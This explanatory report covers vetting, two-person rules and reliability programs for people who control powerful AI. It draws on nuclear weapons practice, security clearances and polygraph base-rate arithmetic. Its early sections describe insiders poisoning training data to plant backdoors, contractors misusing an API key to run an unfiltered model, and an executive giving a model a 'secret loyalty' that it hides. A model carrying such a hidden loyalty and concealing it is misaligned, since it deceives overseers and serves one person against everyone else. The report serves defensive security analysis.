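# Vetting, two-person rules and personnel reliability for people who control powerful AI

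## The people who control powerful AI and how they can be checked

Personnel security deals with harm from people an organization already trusts, such as employees, contractors and leaders. Nuclear weapons programs and intelligence agencies rely on it heavily, and airlines, banks and casinos have their own versions. Its best-known tool is vetting, which means checking a person's past, circumstances and character before they take a position of trust, and sometimes while they hold it. Other tools include watching people at work and dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone.

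The same methods now matter for artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable AI systems. In those companies, and in the governments that use their products, a few people can copy, alter, deploy or direct the systems. These people are AI controllers, a term that covers an engineer with the right login as well as a chief executive or a general. Whether anyone can select and check them well enough to trust them with that power depends on what each of them could do alone.

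### Who the AI controllers are

Some staff can copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. One person with access to the weights and a way to move a large file could steal them alone. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, warned that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a copy leaves the company, its new holder can retrain it to drop its safety measures, and none of the developer's safeguards apply.

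A person can also misuse a model without copying it. Companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, and some internal versions lack the safety filters that public versions have. Some of the people with access work for other firms. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks with no filter blocking dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights.

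Other staff shape what a model learns and what it refuses. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides the harm they could do into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. The main way to do either is to poison the training data. An outsider can plant text on public websites and hope it gets through the company's filters, whereas an insider can study the filters first and write data that will pass them. The data that companies use late in training to refine a model's behavior comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably also screen this data less carefully.

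A small amount of poisoned training data may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers did this with 250 malicious documents in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models are small, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many documents the largest models would require. Cruder interference, such as deleting or scrambling weights, is easier to catch because developers can compare the model with snapshots saved throughout training.

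Executives seldom touch training data, but they have powers that no engineer has. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews that would otherwise catch them. In their worst case, a chief executive gives a model a secret loyalty, which disposes it to serve that person's interests in all sorts of situations, without a trigger, and to hide that it is doing so. They judged that the models of the time were not capable of this but might soon be. It is uncertain how much an executive could do alone. Somebody else would probably have to prepare the training data and keep quiet about it, but AI systems that can do the engineers' work would reduce the need for such help. This worry is behind the literature on AI-enabled coups. A single board member has less power, but can vote,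 read confidential plans and press for a chief executive's removal.

Officials who direct a state's use of AI don't need access to the model weights. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) reports that AI models now run on classified networks of the US Department of War, and that the department's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. AI systems also reportedly help identify and rank targets in live operations. A senior official may be able to decide alone whom such a system watches or what it looks for, at least until the order reaches someone who could refuse it.

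### What makes someone an insider

An insider is someone whose authorized access could lead to harm, whether or not they intend it. Official US usage is similar. Pistillo and colleagues quote the National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body, which defines the threat as harm that a person with authorized access does "wittingly or unwittingly". US agencies therefore count carelessness and honest mistakes as insider threats, as well as malice.

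Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, use a narrower definition in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). For them, people become insiders only when they abuse the trust placed in them and act in a way that could do harm, so a loyal engineer is not an insider. The broader definition counts every AI controller as an insider from the first day, without implying wrongdoing. It suits this subject better because a company has to put its safeguards in place before it knows who will betray its trust.

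### Five ways that trust fails

Theft is the most familiar insider risk. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder that company staff had found in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. He had worked there since July 2025 and had no authority to join meetings in that room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). If the allegation is true, the case fits Martin and Mercer's observation that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them. Tucker's Associated Press article *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reported that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does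 not explain what he wanted with the recordings. A court has ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, but that is not a finding of guilt. Elsewhere, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and there are probably more cases that nobody has made public.

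*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on hidden flaws in AI, describes an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code. A Chinese news outlet, cited by Reuters, reported the allegation. This is weak, third-hand evidence, but if it is true, the intern didn't need a senior position to sabotage the training.

Coercion by outsiders is different because someone other than the insider intends the harm. For example, an authoritarian country's security service might threaten an engineer's relatives there unless the engineer hands over a password. The engineer may be honest, loyal and healthy, and a character check would find nothing wrong. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to tell regulators whether staff learn to recognize coercion and have a confidential way to report being targeted. Martin and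 Mercer treat outside influence as a matter of degree, from the insider who acts alone to the one whom a foreign state manipulates, directs or coerces. They consider insiders whom a capable outside power recruits and directs the most dangerous.

An insider may also deliberately seize power by taking control of the system itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite a small case from city government, in which Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fiber-optic network to deny the city control over parts of it. The AI counterpart would be an executive with a model secretly loyal to them. No such case is known. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for executive misconduct, but these only loosely support the concern about such an executive. The leaders in all three cases deceived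 investors, customers or regulators for commercial gain and were not trying to take power, though the cases do show that senior people can hide wrongdoing inside a large organization for years.

The last failure is value drift, a gradual change in what a person wants or thinks permissible. Suppose a safety researcher joins a company determined to block any release that looks dangerous. She accepts one exception because a competitor is about to release something worse, then a slightly larger one, and after four years she approves a release she would once have resigned over. She has not lied and is not working for a foreign government. Organizations can change in a similar way, and their changes are easier to document. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, arguing that a developer who pauses alone may leave the world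 less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, regards this as a broken promise. It may equally be a reasoned response to changed circumstances, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. Judging a change in one person is harder still, because people don't publish a record of how their values have changed.

### Selecting, watching and arranging power

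An organization can act against these failures by selecting people, by watching them once they are in place, and by arranging power so that less depends on any one of them.

Martin and Mercer describe a similar threefold model of personnel security. Pre-trust measures are checks made before deciding to trust someone, such as verifying identity, looking for a criminal record, confirming education and past jobs, and sometimes asking about debts or associates. In-trust measures begin once the person has access, and include continuous monitoring, support for staff, and confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both. Their paper applies this model to AI systems as insiders, so that an AI system's test results, for instance, take the place of a job applicant's CV. The model comes from decades of practice with people, and this section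 is concerned with its use on people. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that much of that practice has only a limited basis in evidence.

Good governance and culture make selection and monitoring work better. Arranging power overlaps with these foundations, but a rule that two people must approve a critical act holds even where selection and monitoring have both failed. Anthropic's plans for protecting its model weights, kept on the page that logs changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), are an example. In October 2024 the company said it would end standing high-level access to the weights and grant only temporary access, with the fewest permissions possible, after a written justification and another employee's approval. These were non-binding descriptions of future measures, but they illustrate the approach fairly well because the same requirements would apply to any engineer.

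Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity, which helps show what each safeguard can address. Vetting deals with motive, while access limits and joint approval reduce opportunity. Monitoring also mostly reduces opportunity, though the prospect of discovery may also deter people. Means are harder to limit, because a powerful internal model increases what any malicious employee can do, and the increase grows with each generation of model.

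One of three known weaknesses of selection is that applicants can lie about who they are. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes applicants who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs, and says the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient against state-backed infiltrators.

Screening is also difficult because dangerous applicants are rare. The base rate is the share of a screened population that has the trait or intention the screener is looking for. Among people who apply to an AI company, the base rate of future saboteurs is presumably tiny. Even a fairly accurate test will therefore flag many more harmless people, called false positives, than dangerous ones, because there are so many more harmless people to test. The company then has to turn away or investigate many innocent people, or relax the test and let some of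 the dangerous ones through.

Timing is the third. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became active after joining, and that people who join already intending harm are less common. The true proportion of infiltrators may be higher than the recorded one, because a trained infiltrator is probably better at avoiding discovery than a disgruntled employee. Even so, a check at hiring cannot find a grievance, a threat or a change of values that arises years later. Only watching and arranging power can deal with those, and watching can fail too. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official with access to counterintelligence secrets, passed them to a foreign adversary and hid it for decades.

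### Whether the checks reach the top

Any check can therefore be assessed by which of the five failures it addresses and whether it applies to the people at the top. The second criterion is easy to overlook because organizations usually design checks for people lower in the hierarchy. Managers screen applicants and security teams monitor staff, but both ultimately answer to executives who may be able to override them.

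Anthropic has set the right goal for protection against insiders but, by its own account, has not reached it, which shows how difficult the problem is. In May 2025 it amended its policy so that the security standard then protecting its most capable models excluded all sophisticated insiders, where previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones under a state's control. Delaney and colleagues quote its February 2026 risk report, in which the company concedes that defending against such people would take more investment in security than it had yet made. In the same month, as thezvi notes, Anthropic recommended that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

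Anthropic does require other people's approval for some decisions. Under its 2026 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the company's risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve a report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk that already exists. Mowshowitz would prefer all four to approve any substantial increase in capability. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers. These powers apply to decisions that the chief executive discloses, and would help against a chief executive who secretly tampered with a model only if somebody else noticed.

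## How nuclear weapons programs certify reliability

Since the Cold War, the United States has certified the people who handle its nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Officials check people before giving them nuclear duties, keep observing them afterwards, and remove them when doubts arise. The program has run long enough to have a record of failures.

### What reliability means

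In these programs, reliability means performing assigned duties dependably. A reliable missile technician arrives sober and rested, follows the checklist, and can still follow it in an emergency.

Reliability is different from loyalty. A patriotic technician who drinks heavily is loyal but unreliable, and Robert Hanssen, who was disloyal, did his ordinary FBI work well enough to keep a senior post while he was spying. Reliability also differs from good character, since an honest and kind person may still freeze under pressure. Good judgment is another separate quality, and it matters most when instructions don't cover the situation or seem wrong. In 1973, for example, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

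The criteria in the Department of Defense's current manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), include dependability, alertness and technical skill, but also integrity, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. Officials who certify a person therefore vouch for more than anyone can test. The U.S. Army taught in a course text that the unpredictability of human behavior "precludes any positive test of reliability". In practice, officials look for reasons to doubt a person and certify the person if they find none.

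### From Sculthorpe to the current manual

One starting point for the program was a 1958 incident at RAF Sculthorpe, an American air base in Norfolk, England. Another was the work of Eli Flyer, a psychologist who studied how the Air Force could screen out unsuitable airmen.

Accounts of the Sculthorpe incident differ. In Hansard (1962), the record of British parliamentary debates, the MP Tom Driberg described a deranged master sergeant who had threatened to explode an atom bomb. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that the man had shut himself in a shed for eight hours with a revolver and had threatened only to kill himself. Macmillan accepted that the building held some explosive, but said that it held no fissionable material and that a nuclear explosion was impossible. Another MP, Michael Foot, objected that American authorities had just contradicted almost every detail. In both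 accounts, the danger came from the mental breakdown of a man already in a trusted post, which a loyalty check would probably have missed.

The Department of Defense has rewritten its rules several times since. It replaced a 1985 directive with the *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* in 1993, and a 2006 regulation with a manual in 2015. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician, described some changes of the late 1980s in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). Officials could now disqualify someone for aberrant behavior without confirmation from a medical authority. The department also began to call the scheme a peacetime program, because following it in wartime might be impractical. This exemption is worrying because an unstable person could do the most damage in a crisis. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability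 Program*, which Inside Defense (2024) dates to April 2024, simplified procedures so that officials could decide more efficiently.

### How certification works

The Department of Defense classifies positions before it evaluates the people who fill them. A position is critical if its holder has access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to do something dangerous to it, such as arming or disabling it, undetected by normal monitoring. Positions are also critical if their holders could cause a launch or control the codes. A position is controlled if its holder has access without that technical knowledge, or serves as an armed guard. Missile crews therefore hold critical positions, crane operators hold controlled ones, and cooks need no certification. Officials must keep the number of certified positions to the minimum that the mission requires and review the list every year.

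A certifying official, who works closely enough with the unit to observe its members, then reviews the candidate's records. Candidates for critical positions must be eligible for a Top Secret security clearance, and candidates for controlled positions must be eligible for a Secret one. Eligibility is normally based on an investigation completed within the past five years. An official can grant interim certification while an investigation is pending, but may not put two people with interim status in the same two-person team. Candidates also take drug tests and must show that they could become proficient at the job.

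The medical evaluation relies mainly on existing health records. A specially trained clinician decides which facts in them might affect reliability, and evaluates the candidate directly if the records are inadequate. That evaluation includes a mental health consultation only when something indicates a need for one. The clinician then advises the certifying official, who makes the decision.

The same official must interview every candidate in person and explain the standards and the duty to report problems. Certification depends on "an overall common sense judgment", which weighs debt, heavy drinking and past crimes against repayment, treatment and the passage of time. Some facts disqualify a candidate automatically, such as any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks.

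Certified people remain under observation on and off duty, and their supervisors report what they see. They must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's, and must agree to let officials examine their medical, police, employment and credit records.

If a doubt arises about someone's reliability, the certifying official can suspend them from nuclear duties without starting to decertify them. A suspension lasts up to three months at first and can extend to a year. Suspected suicidal behavior always leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. For a decertification, the certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior reviewing official must approve the decision. Decertification goes on the person's permanent record, although the head of the military department or agency can later reinstate them. The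 option of suspension probably makes reporting easier, because a colleague who mentions a friend's sleeplessness may take the friend off duty for a few weeks rather than end their career.

The program does not require certification for some of the people at the top. These include the president, who alone can order a launch, and any reviewing official whose only role is to appoint and certify the certifying official.

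### Other ways to run a reliability program

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) covers the department's nuclear work, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. Its rules give a designated psychologist a formal role alongside the physician and set out a separate evaluation for hallucinogen use. The Defense Department leaves more to the judgment of the clinician who reads the file. Abrams had urged the military to have a physician examine every candidate and to use standardized psychological tests.

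Russian practice differs more. In *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*, William Moon, who managed American assistance to Russia on nuclear security, describes 16 years of joint work. The cooperation began in 1997, when the Russian directorate that guards nuclear warheads asked for a drug and alcohol testing laboratory. American officials had worried that the directorate's unpaid staff might accept bribes.

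The Americans tested people at random across the whole workforce, to deter misconduct and find those with lasting problems. Someone who failed could lose their position and face charges. The Russians mainly checked whether crews were fit for the next operation, testing them for alcohol, drugs and stress just before a warhead transport or a guard shift. The Russians also asked their American counterparts whether there was a test for hangovers, but there wasn't one. They took anyone who failed off that mission, usually without further punishment. At one field exercise, Moon and his colleagues saw a tent where soldiers whose slow reactions suggested stress could sleep or listen to calming music before retaking a computer test.

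The American method is better suited to finding a persistent drinking problem, while the Russian method is better suited to finding someone who is unfit on a given day. The two could be combined, but neither country was interested in doing so. Moon writes as a participant and gives no figures on which method prevented more incidents.

### What removal rates can show

Abrams obtained yearly figures for the American military program from 1975 to 1990. In 1975 the program covered 119,625 people and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. The removal rate reached 5 percent in 1978, fell to 2.6 percent in 1986 and was 2.9 percent in 1990, when officials removed 1,900 of 66,510 people. The program shrank because the military had fewer weapons and storage sites and was replacing some guards with automated surveillance.

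Over the whole period officials removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals, and mental, physical or character traits for 20 percent. Courts-martial, convictions and contempt for authority made up 16 percent, poor attitude 15 percent, alcohol abuse 11 percent and negligence 8 percent. In line with its definition of reliability, the program mostly removed people whose health, habits or conduct made them undependable, and few of these categories have much to do with espionage or sabotage.

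A high removal rate may mean that officials are good at detecting problems, or that they certified too many unsuitable people, since everyone they decertify has passed the initial screening. Suppose one force of 1,000 people includes 40 who are unfit, and another of the same size includes 150. If officials find and remove 30 unfit people from each, both forces have a removal rate of 3 percent, but the first still has 10 unfit people and the second has 120. The rate also includes anyone removed by mistake.

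A falling rate is just as ambiguous. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had grown lax, and thought the fall was mainly due to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Surveys support this reading. In 1980, 27 percent of military respondents reported using drugs in the previous 30 days. In 1988, only 9 percent reported any use in the previous year. The threat of dismissal may have made respondents less candid, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall.

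Abrams had weaker grounds for concluding from the 1990 figures that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. That was the number of people removed over a year, including some removed for negligence or a bad attitude, and it excludes unstable people whom nobody noticed.

### When certified people fail

The Bangor submarine base in Washington State had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and 1,024 certified people. Abrams reports that between January 1989 and January 1990, a Marine guard there killed himself, and three other men linked to the base killed a total of seven people. All four men had been certified, and recent reviews had found no reason to remove them.

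Colleagues had seen some of the warning signs. The Marine had talked of suicide and claimed to be a reincarnated soldier. One of the other men, a submarine technician, drank excessively, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. In another case, the Navy reportedly found nothing wrong with the screening. Better reporting might have helped with some of these men, but not necessarily all.

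Supervisors sometimes have reasons not to enforce reliability standards. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), Abrams describes a company commander at an Army nuclear missile site who ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program for three months, knowing that certified replacements were scarce. The commander decides who is reliable but also has to fill the shifts, so strict enforcement can make the commander's job harder. In an Army missile battalion, 23 certified people whom drug dealers had named as users kept their positions because there was no hard evidence against them.

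Two later scandals involved groups. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency exams, and that others had known and kept quiet. The officers may well have been able to do their jobs, but the exams no longer gave good evidence of it, and peer reporting failed because the peers were involved. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, investigators found in 2016 that airmen from the force guarding nuclear missiles had been using LSD, and courts-martial followed. The airmen had hidden their drug use from their supervisors. It should have disqualified them, because guards must meet the program's standards or an equivalent set, and LSD is the standard example of a drug that can cause flashbacks.

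### Ten mistakes and the cases behind them

Other secure organizations have failed in similar ways. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected cases from many fields and drew ten lessons, each a warning against a common assumption.

| Mistaken assumption | A case against it |
|---|---|
| Serious insiders exist only in other organizations | Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, after a security reorganization aimed at outside attackers |
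| Background checks solve the problem | Thieves kidnapped two Northern Ireland bank managers' families in 2004 to get into a vault that only two managers together could open |
| Organizations will act on warning signs | Major Nidal Hasan, whose colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombers, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
| Insiders do not conspire | A group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
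| One strong barrier is enough | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal they studied, in about five minutes each on average |
| Culture and morale matter little | Guards at the Y-12 uranium site in Tennessee ignored alarms in 2012 while an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke in |
| Insiders do not know how to get around safeguards | Robert Hanssen searched an FBI database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation |
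| Staff follow the security rules | Managers of the guard force at Y-12 told guards in advance which buildings mock attackers would target |
| Only malicious insiders matter | Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, probably mailed anthrax in 2001 to draw attention to the threat |
| Prevention is enough | In 2010 a Japanese regulator discouraged a drill for an earthquake causing a nuclear accident, so the prefecture practiced for heavy snow |

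Bunn and Sagan chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The Hasan case is the most relevant to reliability programs because those programs depend heavily on colleagues and supervisors. Removing an officer was slow and cumbersome, the Army was short of psychiatrists like Hasan, and his superiors knew he would soon transfer to another base. His written reviews stayed positive.

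Ron Schouten, a psychiatrist, examined the same problem among people who work on nuclear command and control in *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019). He cites a study of 49 cases of computer sabotage, which found that managers or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior in 97 percent of them. The study cannot show how well such behavior predicts sabotage, because it started from known saboteurs and didn't count harmless employees who behaved the same way. Schouten also cites a survey that asked staff at a large energy organization what would stop them from intervening. The main obstacles were doubts about whether they were reading the behavior correctly and not knowing how to respond. Staff were also less likely to act if the colleague was senior, which is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on them to report executives.

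Like Martin and Mercer, Schouten thinks most insiders who do harm probably become a threat after joining. Insiders' motives have also changed. In a Defense Department study of American spies, 74 percent of those in the 1980s group spied for money alone, compared with 7 percent of those from 1990 to 2007, when divided loyalties were the most common motive. A screener who had learned from the earlier cases to look mainly for debt would have missed many of the later ones.

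Ivins's case is harder to classify. He was a leading anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute. The anthrax mailings killed five people and made at least 17 others ill, but Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Bunn and Sagan think he did not intend to kill many people and wanted to revive interest in the danger of anthrax, though they say he may also have wanted money from vaccine patents and the admiration of a colleague. Schouten considers his motives undetermined. Ivins did not work with nuclear weapons, but his case is relevant to the same approach. He would have passed a check for sympathy with al-Qaeda. Attention to his health and conduct had a better chance of revealing the risk, and he did lose access to the anthrax laboratory after a series of safety violations, but not until after the mailings.

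### What carries over to AI

Some jobs at AI companies resemble nuclear duties because the company can write down the steps in advance and a missed step is visible. These include moving model weights to a new data center, granting access to them and releasing a model. The military's definition of a critical position also fits well, because it depends on what someone could do with their access and knowledge without being detected by normal monitoring. By that test, a junior engineer who can alter training data may need closer checking than a vice president who cannot. The Russian practice of checking people just before an operation would suit companies that grant access to weights only for a limited time and purpose.

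Other parts would be harder to copy. The Defense Department can see a service member's health records without asking permission, which private employers cannot do. Companies competing for a few outstanding researchers would have the same incentive as the commander short of certified soldiers to overlook problems.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons programs and AI companies is that nuclear duties are fixed and drilled, so a crew member who departs from the checklist has plainly done something wrong. AI research is open-ended, and a researcher who changes the training data unexpectedly may be doing exactly what the company hired her to do. Her manager can judge whether she is sober, careful with passwords and honest about her results, but may be unable to tell a promising experiment from a backdoor. Dependability can even increase the risk when the threat is an executive, because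 an engineer who reliably carries out assigned duties may also follow an instruction to give a model a secret loyalty.

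## Security clearances and the difficulty of predicting rare betrayal

A dependable person may still betray an employer, and governments mainly use security clearances to predict who will. A clearance is a government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. Officials assess trustworthiness by looking at how someone has lived and predicting how that person will probably behave with secrets. A supervisor can observe reliability every day, but usually discovers that a prediction of trustworthiness was wrong only after a betrayal.

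The American rules are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The director of national intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. Officials must weigh all the reliable information they have about a person, past and present, favorable and unfavorable, and decide whether that person is "an acceptable security risk", an approach called the whole-person concept. According to the guidelines, there is "no positive test for allegiance", so officials look for signs of disloyalty, much as those who certify people for nuclear duties look for reasons to doubt them.

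### How a clearance works

The applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. The process depends heavily on honest answers. Officials normally refuse anyone who won't answer or who lies, even about something that might not have led to a refusal if the applicant had disclosed it.

Investigators then compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and for higher clearances they interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), add a polygraph. The agency that runs most of these investigations says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software makes many small decisions and passes the results to a human, but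 it can't reveal a grievance that no record mentions.

Next, an official called an adjudicator weighs the findings under thirteen guidelines. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. For example, debts count for less if the applicant lost a job and is repaying them. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, whereas in a criminal trial it would favor the accused. The adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or with conditions that reduce a particular risk.

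A 1995 executive order entitles applicants who are refused a clearance to written reasons, a chance to reply and ask for a review, and an appeal to a panel. The agency still makes the final decision, and the guidelines create no right to challenge it in court.

Clearances need periodic renewal. In May 2026, questionnaire updates every five years replaced periodic reinvestigations for defense contractors, according to Smith's (2026) *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*.

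The guidelines do not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges. A president could therefore direct a military AI system without passing the checks that its technicians must pass.

### Vulnerability and intention

Two of the thirteen guidelines come closest to measuring intention. Guideline A, on allegiance, covers support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism against the United States. Guideline C covers conduct that shows a preference for another country.

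Four others deal partly or mainly with vulnerability, meaning the ways in which somebody else could put pressure on the person:

- Foreign influence (B) includes relatives abroad whom a foreign government could threaten.
- Sexual behavior (D) matters partly because someone could use it for blackmail.
- Personal conduct (E) includes dishonesty, and also secrets that could damage a person's reputation or career.
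- Financial considerations (F) include debts that might push a person into crime. They also include unexplained wealth, which may mean that the person is already selling secrets.

Guidelines G, H and I cover alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions, which raise questions about judgment and self-control. Officials are not allowed to hold mental health counseling alone against anyone. The remaining guidelines, J to M, cover criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

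A person can be vulnerable to coercion without having done anything wrong, and can often reduce that vulnerability. Someone who tells their spouse about an affair removes most of a blackmailer's power, and an adjudicator can count the disclosure in their favor. Clearances therefore address coercion better than a simple test of character would. But vulnerability predicts betrayal poorly, because many people have debts or foreign relatives and very few become spies.

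### Why rare betrayal defeats a fairly accurate test

Research on the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, gives the clearest account of this problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) analyzed 57 studies of the polygraph's accuracy, all involving specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In people untrained in beating the test, the polygraph distinguished lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection.

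Screening is harder than investigating a known incident because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. An honest employee may not know whether a careless remark at dinner counts as revealing classified information. Screening applicants is harder still, since the examiner has to infer future spying from past conduct of a different kind. The National Research Council considered the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

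The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be. Its accuracy index was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, it would also flag 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. Only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who failed would be a spy.

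The same calculation works for any test and any population. Let *b* be the base rate of guilt. Let *s* be the share of guilty people whom the test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. Among *N* people, *bN* are guilty and the test flags *sbN* of them. The other *(1 − b)N* are innocent, and the test flags *f(1 − b)N* of them. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is the number of guilty people flagged divided by the number of all people flagged. *N* cancels out, leaving:

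**chance of guilt = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))**

In the committee's example, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16. The fraction is 0.0008 divided by about 0.1606, so the chance of guilt is 0.5 percent.

Failing the test multiplies the odds of guilt by *s/f*, which here is five. That is real evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise only to about 1 to 200. A test that caught 8 of the 10 spies would have to flag only 8 loyal employees, instead of 1,598, for a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent.

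Suppose an AI company gave the same test to a team of 200 people, one of whom planned to steal model weights, a base rate of 0.005. The table also includes a stricter setting from the committee's example, which flags people only if they show stronger signs of deception. The team figures are averages over many such teams.

| Population and setting | Guilty, flagged | Innocent, flagged | Guilty, missed | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
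|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, 10 spies, sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 people, 10 spies, strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |
| 200 people, 1 thief, sensitive | 0.8 | 32 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 200 people, 1 thief, strict | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |

The results for the team look better only because the example assumes that the team includes a thief. If only one team in ten did, the chance that someone flagged at the sensitive setting was guilty would fall from 2.5 percent to about 0.25 percent. Nobody knows what share of real teams include a thief. The strict setting flags few innocent people, but it misses the thief four times out of five.

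A small company could at least investigate 33 people, which is easier than investigating 1,606. But it would put a sixth of the team under suspicion, and some of its best researchers might leave. Retesting everyone who failed would help if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. The chance that someone who failed was guilty would rise from 2.5 percent after one test to about 11 percent after two, but more thieves would escape, because only 64 percent would fail both. In practice, someone who fails a polygraph because being tested makes them anxious will probably be anxious the next time too. The committee thought combining different methods was promising in theory, but found no serious studies of it.

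Doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the National Research Council advised agencies that use it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. Congress directed the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph program based on the council's findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The current clearance guidelines also forbid officials to act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

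The formula applies equally to debts, drinking and foreign contacts. But the guidelines include no estimates of how often these occur among spies and among loyal employees, so an adjudicator has to rely on judgment.

### Four people who passed

Aldrich Ames, Edward Snowden, Aaron Alexis and Jack Teixeira all held security clearances. In each case, officials may have lacked information that already existed, they may have had it and failed to act, or there may have been nothing to find when they granted the clearance.

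#### Aldrich Ames

Ames joined the CIA full-time in 1962 and began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in 1985. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), his betrayal led to the execution of ten Soviet sources. At his entry polygraph, he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle. He passed, and the background investigation found nothing against him in police or credit records. He said he first considered selling secrets more than 20 years after he was hired, so no check in 1962 could have found such a plan.

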